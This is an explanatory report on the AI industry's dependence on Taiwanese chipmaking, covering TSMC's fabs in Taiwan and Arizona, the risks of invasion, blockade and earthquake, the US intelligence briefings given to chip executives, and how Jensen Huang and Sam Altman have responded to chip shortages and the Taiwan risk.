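# What AI company leaders have said about Taiwan and the risk to chip supply

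## Why AI chips depend on Taiwan, and what executives were warned

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips, including nearly all of those used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). China claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, AI companies would lose their main source of new computing power, and factories elsewhere would need years to make up the loss.

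Jensen Huang's Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. Sam Altman's OpenAI, Dario Amodei's Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI and SpaceX all need AI chips in very large numbers. These leaders favour different remedies. Huang wants to keep Taiwan at the centre of the industry and add factories in other countries, Altman and Musk want the world to have far more chip factories, and Amodei has argued chiefly for withholding advanced chips from China. Evidence about their views comes from on-the-record remarks and journalists' unnamed sources. Legal filings also provide much of the evidence, though they state a company's position and not its chief executive's.

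### From design to server

Nvidia designs its chips in California, where engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of tiny components. The two broad stages after design are manufacturing on wafers, followed by assembly, testing and packaging, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Nvidia outsources both. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, which in practice is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry.

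TSMC builds chips on thin silicon discs, called wafers, in factories called fabs. AI processors need leading-edge manufacturing, meaning the most advanced processes available. TSMC labels these 4 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm and so on; a smaller number marks a newer generation, not the size of any actual feature on the chip. In a February 2026 New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle reported that TSMC does this manufacturing for Nvidia mostly in its Taiwanese plants.

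The processor also needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make most of it, so memory is less tied to Taiwan than the processor is. However, TrendForce (2026) reported from TSMC's April earnings call that the company's 3 nm process is also used for base dies, the chips at the bottom of a memory stack.

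Manufacturers then join the processor and memory into one working unit. This step, called advanced packaging, places them close enough together for data to pass between them very quickly. It requires separate, specialised plants, most of which are in Taiwan. The technology blog Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* describes packaging as a tighter constraint than wafers, and forecasts that one site, a converted display factory, will process more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026.

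Server assembly is the easiest part of the supply chain to move. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, makes AI servers for Nvidia, but roughly 65% of its manufacturing is in China, with other factories in India, Mexico and the United States, according to Chan (2026) in *We do not believe this is a bubble*. The industry depends on Taiwan for the middle of the chain, the wafers and the packaging.

AI companies would still depend on TSMC if they switched from Nvidia to another chip designer. Google and Amazon design AI processors that these companies can rent instead, but TSMC makes those too. In October 2026, the Taiwanese broadcaster SET reported that analysts saw orders for AI graphics processors, Nvidia's product, rising together with orders for application-specific chips, which include Google's and Amazon's (三立新聞網, *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！*, 2026). Data centres also rely on TSMC for the general-purpose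 processors that sit beside AI chips. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that whichever of the three main processor architectures prevails, its designers are "almost all TSMC's customers" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Anthropic, which runs its models on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, discloses the dependence on Taiwan in its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

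### Taiwan's share, and what Arizona makes

Published figures differ slightly and support only a rough estimate that Taiwan makes nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. Mickle puts Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 90%. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 97% at Davos in January 2026, which the newspaper called a slight overstatement of industry estimates. Chan writes that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. TSMC's share was once almost the same as Taiwan's, but the company now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and neither journalist defines "advanced".

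Arizona is the main attempt to reduce Taiwan's share. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in Phoenix on 4 December 2026. Over time, it intends to make 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm chips there and a later generation, A14, with advanced packaging on site, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Only one fab was in production when GeekRadar checked TSMC's own status page for *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives dates for moving equipment into the later buildings, and *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, has the newest schedule for the second fab.

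| TSMC plant in Arizona | State in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
| Second fab | Building complete, equipment going in; 3 nm chips in volume due in the third quarter of 2027 | 张 |
| Third fab | Equipment due from September 2027; 2 nm and newer chips by the end of the decade | Chen, GeekRadar |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | Chen |
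| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026; no production date | GeekRadar |
| First packaging plant | Early construction; no production date | GeekRadar |

Much of what the first fab makes is not for AI. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 for products including iPhones, iPads and watches. The fab also makes AI chips, and City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* puts its yield, the proportion of chips that work, on a par with that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. In October 2025 Huang went to Phoenix to mark the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States, but Mickle points out that the chip was unfinished and had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In June 2025 TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that the fab's first batch of chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD (Advanced Micro Devices, Nvidia's nearest American rival) was also sent to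 Taiwan for packaging.

Until TSMC has a packaging plant running in Arizona, a stoppage in Taiwan would also hold up many American-made AI chips. GAO found that the US Commerce Department had cancelled or paused its awards under a national programme for advanced packaging, and had no detailed plan for meeting the law that requires the programme.

TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona investment in July 2026, bringing its commitment to $265 billion and 12 chip and packaging facilities, according to NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. (President Trump said $365 billion at the December ceremony, and TSMC corrected him.) Yet the company is building faster in Taiwan. On the October call, 张 reports, Wei spoke of 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. Once every announced Arizona fab is running, the state should hold around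 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips, according to the City of Phoenix, but most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

### Invasion, blockade, earthquake

Supply could stop in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. An invasion could destroy the fabs or put them in Chinese hands. Chipmaking is concentrated in Hsinchu, which adds to this risk because the city is next to the beaches best suited to a landing from the sea. Mickle notes that Taiwan's government discouraged manufacturing there after the Second World War for that reason.

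A naval blockade that closed the sea and air around Taiwan could halt the chip trade without an attack on any fab, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and exports every chip by ship or aircraft. How long the blockade lasted would matter most, since customers could use their stocks for a while and production could resume when it ended. In late December 2025 the Chinese military held live-fire exercises around the island, and Taiwanese officials said some rounds landed closer than before.

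Earthquakes, which are common in Taiwan, also threaten chip production. TSMC partly protects itself by spreading each process over several sites. Borecraft counts five fab phases starting 2 nm production at the same time, so an earthquake or contamination accident at one of them would not stop all 2 nm production. Having several sites on the same island would help little in a blockade. Only plants abroad would reduce that risk, and only if they can produce finished chips.

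### The warnings

US officials had been warning chip executives about the military danger since 2021. That autumn the White House invited several of them, including Pat Gelsinger of Intel, to a classified briefing on how a blockade or invasion would affect chip production. Mickle's account of the briefing is based on seven people familiar with it. The executives were sceptical. Much of the information had already appeared in the press, and they doubted that President Xi Jinping would seize Taiwan because it would damage China's own economy.

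Their doubt is a version of the "silicon shield", the theory that Taiwan's importance in chipmaking deters China from attacking it. Many in Taiwan, including former President Tsai Ing-wen, hold this theory. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cast doubt on its assumption that Beijing would weigh economic loss heavily. That month Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told chip executives that governments would take territory even if it hurt their economies, and he urged the industry to study its exposure. The American remedy is to make more chips at home, but if Taiwan's near-monopoly protects it, each fab that opens in Arizona slightly reduces that protection. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking in the United States.

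The industry did commission a study. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, hired the consulting firm McKinsey, which in 2022 delivered a confidential report of about 20 pages. Mickle obtained its main estimates of what would follow if Taiwan's chips stopped coming:

- US economic output would fall by 11%, or about $2.5 trillion.
- China's would fall by 16%, or about $2.8 trillion.
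- Many of the largest US technology companies could run for several months on the chips they had before their businesses broke down.

McKinsey expected the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression. Its report remains confidential, so outsiders cannot check the assumptions, and officials who wanted the industry to support new American plants had encouraged the work. Still, other estimates are similar in scale. Bloomberg Economics put the worldwide cost of a conflict above $10 trillion. The McKinsey figures also predate the boom in AI spending, which has tied the American economy more closely to Taiwanese chips. The second McKinsey figure matters most for the silicon shield because it implies that China would suffer the deeper slump.

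Warnings and subsidies did not produce the orders that Washington wanted. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, had $50 billion from the CHIPS Act of August 2022 to support American chipmaking, but she could not get enough companies to commit to buying what the new plants would make. She asked the heads of US intelligence for help. In July 2023 William Burns, director of the CIA, and Avril Haines, director of national intelligence, gave a classified briefing in a secure room in Silicon Valley. Huang, Tim Cook of Apple and Lisa Su of AMD attended, and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm joined by video. Burns and Haines told them that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open". Mickle's account of the meeting is based on five unnamed people. It does not record any reaction from Huang or mention anyone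 from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI attending.

The 2027 date had been public since March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander for the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become manifest within six years. His remark reflected a judgement that Xi wanted his forces to be ready to take the island by 2027. Being ready to attack is different from deciding to, which Xi may never do, and many defence planners doubt that China could move so soon. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook, and Lisa Su* keeps this distinction in its account of the briefing, writing that Beijing "could be prepared" to move by that year. So far Beijing has maintained its claim to Taiwan without acting on its threats, a situation that Hallam (2026), in *Taiwan's Lai*, calls an uneasy stalemate.

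### Why the buyers stayed

After the briefing, the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, six people close to the industry told Mickle. One reason was that chips from US plants cost over 25% more. They were also a generation older, because Taiwan's government unofficially requires TSMC to introduce its newest technology on the island first. Intel and Samsung had plants in the United States, but their technology had fallen behind TSMC's. No company wanted to bear the extra cost alone while its competitors kept buying in Taiwan. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey summed up the executives' thinking as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed".

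The executives responded more to the threat of tariffs than to the intelligence they had been given. Early in 2025 Trump told Huang at the White House that he planned to tax imported semiconductors, according to two people familiar with the meeting. Huang and Wei then agreed that Nvidia would buy more chips made in Arizona, which would let TSMC build more plants there, and within weeks TSMC had promised another $100 billion. This account also comes from unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment.

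The investigation's headline accuses Silicon Valley of having long ignored the danger. Mickle quotes John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that the problem "was never going to be solved overnight" because new plants are slow to get running. The Arizona plants lend him some support. TSMC announced the first in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. At that pace, a fab ordered the day after the 2023 briefing would have opened around the end of 2027, and its chips would still have needed packaging in Taiwan. No other foundry could match TSMC's best processes. Neuffer's defence is weaker on TSMC's own American capacity. Mickle reports that the company had planned six fabs in Arizona but had only enough orders to justify three, because too few customers would pay more for somewhat older chips. Buying those chips would have been expensive and would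 not have ended the dependence on Taiwan, but Nvidia and Apple could have committed to it two years before the threat of tariffs made them do so.

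## Jensen Huang: keep Taiwan at the centre and add factories elsewhere

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects Taiwan to remain the centre of chipmaking for a long time. He sees new plants in the United States, Europe and Japan as adding to Taiwan's capacity, not replacing it, and believes that making the same products in several places makes supply more resilient. He has made this argument repeatedly since 2024, mostly in answer to reporters' questions. He does not discuss a Chinese invasion or blockade in any of these reported remarks, although he attended the 2023 intelligence briefing.

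### His remarks from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 Huang's main concern was a shortage of AI chips. He dined in Taipei with C.C. Wei and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, and told reporters that the "single greatest challenge in AI" was increasing capacity. He said Taiwan was "so central" to the rebirth of the computer industry. He had just made his first visit to mainland China in four years and declined to answer questions about Nvidia's business there (Lee, 2024, *Nvidia billionaire Jensen Huang dines with TSMC execs in Taiwan*).

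When reporters asked about US tariffs in May 2025, Huang said Taiwan would "remain at the centre of the technology ecosystem" and would thrive "before, after, throughout" (Fortune, *Global chip giants gather as the sector grapples with tariffs*, 2025).

That November he told staff at TSMC's annual sports day in Hsinchu County, "Nvidia is not possible without you." Wei said Huang had asked him for wafers, but Wei would not say how many. According to the Taipei Times, reporters asked Huang whether the rivalry between the United States and China in AI would affect Taiwan's position. He replied that AI would influence every country and company and that Taiwan played a pivotal role in its development. His reported answer did not address the rivalry.

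In March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Huang was asked about global supply chains and the safety of Nvidia's operations abroad. He expressed concern for the company's 6,000 employees in Israel and said Nvidia was 100% committed to both Israel and Taiwan. He said he was certain that the world would depend on Taiwan for a very long time (FTV News, *‘The world will depend on Taiwan for a very long time’*, 2026). In late May, over dinner with Taiwanese technology executives, he said Taiwan's chip industry was a decade ahead of competitors, even after the Chinese company Huawei had proposed a new approach to chipmaking (TaiwanPlus, *Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

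*Jensen Huang sidesteps geopolitical questions about Taiwan* (TVBS News, 2026) describes an exchange between Huang and a BBC reporter in Taipei on 2 June 2026. She asked how confident he was that Taiwan would stay secure enough for Nvidia to keep deepening its commitments there. Huang said that resilient supply chains depend on diversification and redundancy, meaning spare ways to make a product if one fails, and pointed to the American plants of TSMC, Foxconn and three other suppliers. She then asked whether Nvidia was supporting Taiwan's silicon shield. He replied that its strategy was to keep investing in Taiwan's expertise, and again mentioned diversification. When she continued, he told her, "I've already answered a lot of questions" and "come up with a new one", and the room laughed. He did not say how likely he thought a conflict was.

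Huang made his most political remarks on 21 July 2026 in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening its first US plant. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan 'epicenter' of advanced electronics manufacturing* (2026) quotes him calling the island the "most advanced epicenter" of the electronics industry. President Trump had repeatedly accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry. Huang did not name Trump, but said that "Taiwan saved the American semiconductor industry" and that Japan might otherwise have taken it over. He said Taiwanese companies were expanding in the United States voluntarily, out of business judgement and trust. He also said there was no need to "point a gun" at Taiwan, as Lee (2026) words it in *Jensen Huang says no need to 'point a gun' at Taiwan*.

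Washington had applied a good deal of pressure. In 2025, Taiwan promised more investment in the United States while trying to avoid a 32% tariff. Mickle's unnamed sources said Trump's plan to tax chips came before Huang and Wei agreed on more production in Arizona. In Fort Worth, Huang did not comment on whether subsidies had influenced the Taiwanese companies, the news agency ANI reported in *Nvidia CEO* (2026).

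Nvidia's message had not changed by mid-November 2026. Deepu Talla, a vice-president, told a US–Taiwan technology forum in Silicon Valley that "Nvidia loves Taiwan" and repeated that the island was important to the company's supply chain, SET reported.

### Forty per cent of what?

Huang's claim that plants abroad only add capacity conflicts with one reading of US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 40% target, which became a public dispute in Taiwan after the two governments reached a trade deal early in 2026. Journalists have described the target as 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain, of its chipmaking capacity, or of TSMC's total output. These are different quantities, since a supply chain also includes packaging and server assembly. The base year matters more to Taiwan, because moving 40% of today's capacity to the United States would mean closing fabs on the island, while 40% of a much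 larger future total could consist entirely of new fabs.

Huang interprets the target as adding capacity rather than moving it out of Taiwan. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA CEO Pushes Back on “Shift” Narrative* that when reporters in Taiwan asked Huang about a transfer of capacity, he said "increasing" was the right word. He called the trade deal a "win-win". He said TSMC would have to add a tremendous amount of capacity over the next decade, some of it in the United States, Europe and Japan and a lot of it still in Taiwan.

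Huang also gave energy as a reason to build abroad. Fabs use large amounts of electricity, and he expects that demand for TSMC's wafers "will far exceed the amount of energy available in Taiwan". This argument applies even if China never attacks, so he can support foreign plants without discussing the military threat. TSMC plans to build most of its new plants in Taiwan, which suggests that power will not stop its growth there soon.

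In March 2026 Huang also doubted that the United States would reach the 40% target. He said TSMC was doing its best to build there, but world demand was rising so fast that this would be "very challenging". American fabs would have to grow much faster than Taiwan's to reach that share.

### If TSMC doubled its capacity

Huang's own forecast offers a test of whether the 40% could all be new capacity. After a banquet for Nvidia's suppliers in Taipei in early 2026, he said Nvidia's demand alone could require TSMC to "more than double its capacity in the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to 'work very hard'* puts TSMC's 2024 capacity at 17 million wafers a year.

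The table compares a transfer with two ways of doubling. For simplicity, it counts all 17 million as coming from Taiwan, although TSMC already had some fabs elsewhere. The last row shows a case where about 30% of new capacity goes abroad, roughly the proportion of plants that Wei described in October 2026.

| Case | Taiwan (million wafers a year) | Abroad (million wafers a year) | Taiwan's share |
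|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 17.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 40% of existing capacity moves to the US | 10.2 | 6.8 | 60% |
| Capacity doubles and the US reaches 40% | 20.4 | 13.6 | 60% |
| Capacity doubles with 30% of the addition abroad | 28.9 | 5.1 | 85% |

Huang is right that Taiwan's output would not have to shrink to meet the target. If total capacity doubled, the United States could have 40% of it while Taiwan's fabs made 20% more wafers than before. If total capacity grew by two-thirds, Taiwan's output could stay the same. But if capacity doubled, the United States would have to make 13.6 million of the 17 million additional wafers, or 80% of the new capacity. That would leave little for Europe, Japan and Taiwan, where Huang also expects TSMC to build, and it is far from what TSMC is planning.

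The last row is closer to those plans and shows how added capacity can leave the world more exposed. Taiwan's share falls from 100% to 85%, but a stoppage there would remove 28.9 million wafers a year instead of 17 million, and customers would have built data centres and businesses that relied on the larger supply. The 5.1 million wafers from abroad would help, especially if governments reserved them for essential uses, but most buyers would still go without. If Taiwan and the rest of the world expanded at the same rate, Taiwan's share would not fall.

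These figures count all wafers, including those for older chips. For AI, the relevant share is of leading-edge chips. The City of Phoenix projects that share at about 30% for Arizona, which is more favourable than the last row, provided the chips can also be packaged in Arizona.

### Do plants abroad weaken the silicon shield?

Many Taiwanese worry about the opposite, that their island will become too easy to replace. The silicon shield is supposed to deter China and give the United States a strong reason to defend Taiwan. Fabs in Arizona could weaken both effects.

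According to Tom's Hardware, Huang assured Taiwan in early 2026 that the shield would survive because the 40% would all be new capacity. The article does not quote him using the word "shield", so it may be the writer's. His reasoning is sound for Taiwanese jobs and output. But deterrence depends on what each government would lose in a war, and more orders for Taiwan's factories would not necessarily increase that loss.

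The United States would lose less if Taiwan fell. If it did reach 40% of a doubled total, it would have capacity for 13.6 million wafers a year at home, or 80% of TSMC's total capacity in 2024. An American president could then let Taiwan fall with less economic damage, even if Taiwan's fabs were busier than ever. China's position would change less. McKinsey expected a deeper slump there than in the United States, and Chinese companies could hardly count on buying from Arizona during a war over Taiwan. New American plants therefore threaten the shield more by reducing the US incentive to defend Taiwan than by reducing China's incentive to avoid a war.

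Taiwan has tried to protect its position with its N-2 policy, which keeps TSMC's overseas plants two generations behind its most advanced process. Zuhair points out that this makes the American supply chain less resilient than its backers suggest, because the critical research would remain outside the United States. Making large numbers of chips in Arizona would still help in a crisis, since slightly older AI chips can do the same work more slowly or with more power.

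The policy exposes a conflict in Huang's position. He wants Taiwan to stay at the centre of the supply chain, but he also wants the chain to cope if one location fails. If Taiwan keeps the ten-year lead he believes it has, the shield still protects it, but no other country can replace what it makes. Building plants elsewhere that could replace Taiwan's output would make customers safer but weaken that protection. Growth can ease this conflict for a while by giving everyone more fabs, but it can't remove it. In his answers to the BBC, Huang touched on both aims but didn't say which should take priority.

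How much this matters depends on whether the shield works, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine cast doubt on that. If economic losses would not deter Beijing, Taiwan gives up little protection against China by letting TSMC build abroad, though it could still lose some American support. The rest of the world gains backup factories. Huang's case for diversification is therefore strongest if China might attack anyway, a possibility he avoids discussing in public.

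### What Nvidia files and spends

Nvidia's management is more guarded when writing to investors. In the annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* describes the company's supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia". Nvidia was expanding into the United States and Latin America, which it expected to "add resiliency and redundancy". Huang gave the BBC nearly the same answer a few months later, but management had added that the expansion would depend on whether local suppliers could reach the required volume in time. The passage does not single out Taiwan. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises company filings, rates the concentration of Nvidia's manufacturing in Asia as a high risk and calls the expansion elsewhere "nascent".

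Nvidia's largest American commitment, described in its sustainability report for fiscal year 2025, is to make up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States with its partners over four years. That figure is the value of the goods, not the cost of building factories, and it is separate from the $500 billion that Taiwan promised to invest in the United States after the trade deal. Spread evenly, Nvidia's plan comes to up to $125 billion a year, almost as much as the company's revenue in the year to January 2025. By mid-2026, Nvidia's sales had grown to a rate of about $356 billion a year, so the same plan would equal only about a third of them. The comparison is rough because the value of a finished AI system includes parts that Nvidia does not sell.

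Other companies pay for most of the factories. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets worldwide in the six months to 26 July 2026, and $39 billion on buying back its own shares. TSMC planned to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025. Nvidia influences where chips are made mainly through its orders. Its cost of revenue, which is largely what it pays outside manufacturers and suppliers, was $44.5 billion in the same six months. That figure covers all countries, including South Korea, where much of the memory comes from. Huang told the BBC reporter that the most direct way to invest in Taiwan was "spending money", and that Nvidia was the largest buyer in the island's technology industry. Nvidia employs about 1,000 people there and plans a headquarters for up to 4,000.

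Nvidia could keep selling from its inventory for some time if Taiwan stopped shipping. It held $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026, equal to about 17 weeks of that quarter's cost of sales. This overstates how long Nvidia could keep selling, since inventory includes components and unfinished products that may still need work in Taiwan. This inventory could get Nvidia through a short blockade but not through the loss of TSMC's plants.

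Huang has commercial reasons for what he says about Taiwan. Nvidia competes with Apple, AMD and others for TSMC's limited capacity, and praising the company in front of its workers helps him maintain a relationship he cannot replace. More fabs anywhere would let Nvidia sell more chips, and promising to make chips in America helps the company with a president who favours tariffs. edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, an extract from Nvidia's annual report, attributes $42.3 billion of the year's $215.9 billion revenue to customers with headquarters in Taiwan, though the end users may be elsewhere. Customers based in China, including Hong Kong, account for another $19.7 billion, and Huang wants to sell more there than US export controls allow. A public warning about a Chinese attack could anger Beijing, unsettle his hosts in Taipei and alarm Nvidia's shareholders, so his silence on the subject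 is poor evidence that he thinks the danger is small.

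## Sam Altman and Elon Musk: build many more chip factories

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, both think the world has far too few chip factories for the AI they want to build. Altman spent late 2023 and 2024 trying to persuade investors and foundries to build dozens more. Musk plans to build his own in Texas. Both based their arguments on a shortage of chips, which is a different problem from China's threat to Taiwan. A new factory can ease the shortage while making the Taiwan risk worse.

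### Altman's network of fabs

Altman's plan became public in January 2024, when Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that he wanted to raise billions of dollars for chip factories around the world (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*). He had approached G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The talks with G42 alone had focused on $8 billion to $10 billion. Intel, TSMC and Samsung were potential partners. This was unusual for an AI company. Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly design chips and pay others to make them, which costs far less than owning factories.

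Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, put the sum at $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the Journal's report, existing foundries such as TSMC would operate the fabs, OpenAI would commit to being a major customer, and other companies could buy chips too.

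The New York Times published the fullest account in September 2024, after speaking to nine people close to the discussions. The Oman Observer reprinted it as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Altman had wanted the United Arab Emirates to pay for several chip plants. Two people briefed on his visit to TSMC's headquarters said he told executives there that his vision would require 36 chip plants and additional data centres, and would take $7 trillion and many years. One of the two said the executives found this so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro". By the time the article appeared, Altman had reduced his target to hundreds of billions of dollars and was focusing on data centres in the United States.

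Altman has publicly denied the $7 trillion figure more than once. In early 2024, soon after the Journal's report, he told Intel's Pat Gelsinger on stage that the number came from one anonymous source and that it was always possible to "find some anonymous source to say something", according to Fierce Electronics. He had also joked online that the sum might as well be eight trillion. When Lex Fridman asked him about this, Altman said he had never claimed to be raising $7 trillion and that he makes jokes "once there's misinformation out in the world" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*).

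OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company had never considered "multitrillion-dollar projects". She added that AI infrastructure built by everyone, over several decades, could cost trillions. Altman may have given TSMC an estimate for the whole world, which others took for a fundraising target, but that doesn't explain why nine people said he had scaled down from trillions.

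### What $7 trillion would buy

The New York Times puts the cost of a chip plant at up to $43 billion. At that price, the 36 plants would cost about $1.5 trillion of the $7 trillion, so most of the money must have been for data centres, the chips to fill them, and power.

Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights said in *Sam Altman's $7T play to save the semiconductor industry* that $7 trillion was about 300 times the cost of one very large fab and some complementary investment. That works out to about $23 billion for each fab and its complementary investment. People often shorten the comparison to "300 fabs", which leaves out the complementary investment. Hutcheson suspected that Altman meant to buy the companies he needed instead of building his own.

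TSMC's largest fabs each process about 100,000 wafers a month. Thirty-six plants of that size would make about 43 million wafers a year, two and a half times TSMC's entire capacity in 2024. Huang forecast a smaller expansion, saying Nvidia's needs could make TSMC more than double its capacity in a decade. At $43 billion each, the chip plants alone would have cost about 50 times TSMC's 2024 capital budget.

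### Why TSMC said no

On the day he became TSMC's chairman in June 2024, C.C. Wei told a Bloomberg columnist who asked about Altman's plans that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe" (Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024)). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*, TSMC needs to keep a fab at least 80% busy and did not foresee enough demand to do that with more than 30 new ones.

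Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had described similar requests at a conference in Japan. He said customers who used to ask for tens of thousands of wafers now wanted "three fabs, five fabs, 10 fabs", and he could "hardly believe that one". He expected demand to fall between the two. Chang did not name the customers, so he may not have had Altman in mind. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs* explains why a foundry would hesitate. Designers of AI chips move to a newer process after two or three years, but a fab takes much longer to pay for itself. If demand then fell, the customers who had asked for the fabs could buy fewer chips, leaving TSMC with expensive plants and too few orders.

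### A shortage is not a blockade

Altman wanted more factories because he feared there would be too few chips for AI to spread widely, according to Bloomberg's sources. They said he believed the industry had to act at once to have enough near the end of the decade. He had also said repeatedly that OpenAI could not get all the chips it needed. He told Fridman that computing power is a commodity like energy, which people will use more of as it gets cheaper, whereas most people own one phone however many are made. He listed making enough chips among the obstacles to expanding computing power, but called energy the hardest.

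Altman brought up China as a competitor in his lobbying. At the White House in September 2024, he warned officials that the United States could fall behind China, and that China would work with the Emirates if America did not. Neither Bloomberg nor the New York Times reported that he was worried about an attack on Taiwan.

In a shortage, demand exceeds what the fabs can make, so any working fab helps. But a disruption in Taiwan could stop most of the chip supply at once, so a fab's location matters as much as its output.

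| Measure | Effect on a shortage | If Taiwan stopped shipping |
|---|---|---|
| More fabs in Taiwan | Eases it once they open | More output lost at once |
| Fabs abroad, packaging in Taiwan | Eases it | Little help, because the chips cannot be finished |
| Fabs and packaging abroad | Eases it | These plants keep supplying |
| Stocks of finished chips | Worsens it while buyers build them up | Help for some months |
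| A new chip design made by TSMC in Taiwan | Helps if the chip does more work per wafer | No help |

Altman's original plan would have reduced exposure to Taiwan as a side effect, because it would have spread fabs around the world. But some White House officials and members of Congress feared that AI infrastructure in the Emirates could give China a back door to American technology. A congressional committee chairman had already asked the Commerce Department to consider sanctions on G42 over its links with Chinese companies, including Huawei.

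### TSMC's caution

In October 2025, just after OpenAI agreed to buy chips from AMD as well as Nvidia, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, pointed out to Altman that both companies depend on TSMC. He asked whether Altman saw a need to expand the foundry market too, and had begun to mention Intel when Altman answered, "I would like TSMC to just build more capacity" (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). Altman treated TSMC's importance as a problem of how many chips it can make. If TSMC did build more, most of the new plants would be in Taiwan, because the company is building fastest there.

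Thompson developed the point a few months later in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), which is about TSMC's reluctance to build fabs rather than the threat from China. The company's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT was setting off a rush to build data centres. A fab takes two to three years to build, so those decisions helped cause the shortage of 2026. Wei acknowledged the shortage that January, when he told investors that cloud companies had called TSMC's silicon the bottleneck and asked him to fix that before worrying about power.

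TSMC's capital spending then rose 37% in 2025, and the company planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Wei said he was "very nervous" about the sum, and that a careless investment on that scale would be "a big disaster". He expected the money to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

Thompson finds this caution rational for TSMC but costly for everyone else. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in its plants, and it must pay them whether or not orders arrive. By building less, TSMC avoids that risk and passes another to the big cloud companies, which lose sales when they cannot get chips. He thinks pleading with TSMC to build more, as Altman did, will fail because it means asking the company to take the risk back, and that only a competitor that could take away its business would change its behaviour. That competitor would have to be Samsung or Intel,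 but chip designers are afraid to use either because moving a chip to a new foundry takes years and the result may be worse.

The shortage shows that Altman was right in 2024 to expect demand to outrun supply and that TSMC was too cautious, but not that the world needed 36 more fabs.

Thompson also predicts that if the industry ever reduces its dependence on Taiwan, it will do so because of competition. He argues that companies will not pay to insure themselves against a war that may never happen, but may pay for a second supplier to avoid losing sales. The executives who ignored the intelligence briefings and kept buying in Taiwan behaved as the first part of his argument predicts. Whether competition reduces the dependence depends on which companies respond to it. New Intel plants in the United States would spread the risk, but Thompson expects TSMC to invest more as well, and any plants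 it builds in Taiwan would add to the risk.

### OpenAI's own chip

Like Google and Amazon, OpenAI has designed a chip for another company to make. On 24 June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, which it designed with the American company Broadcom for inference, the work of running a finished AI model to answer users. OpenAI says its own AI models helped complete the design in nine months. The design then went to TSMC for manufacturing, according to Cherney (2026), in *OpenAI unveils custom chip it designed with Broadcom*.

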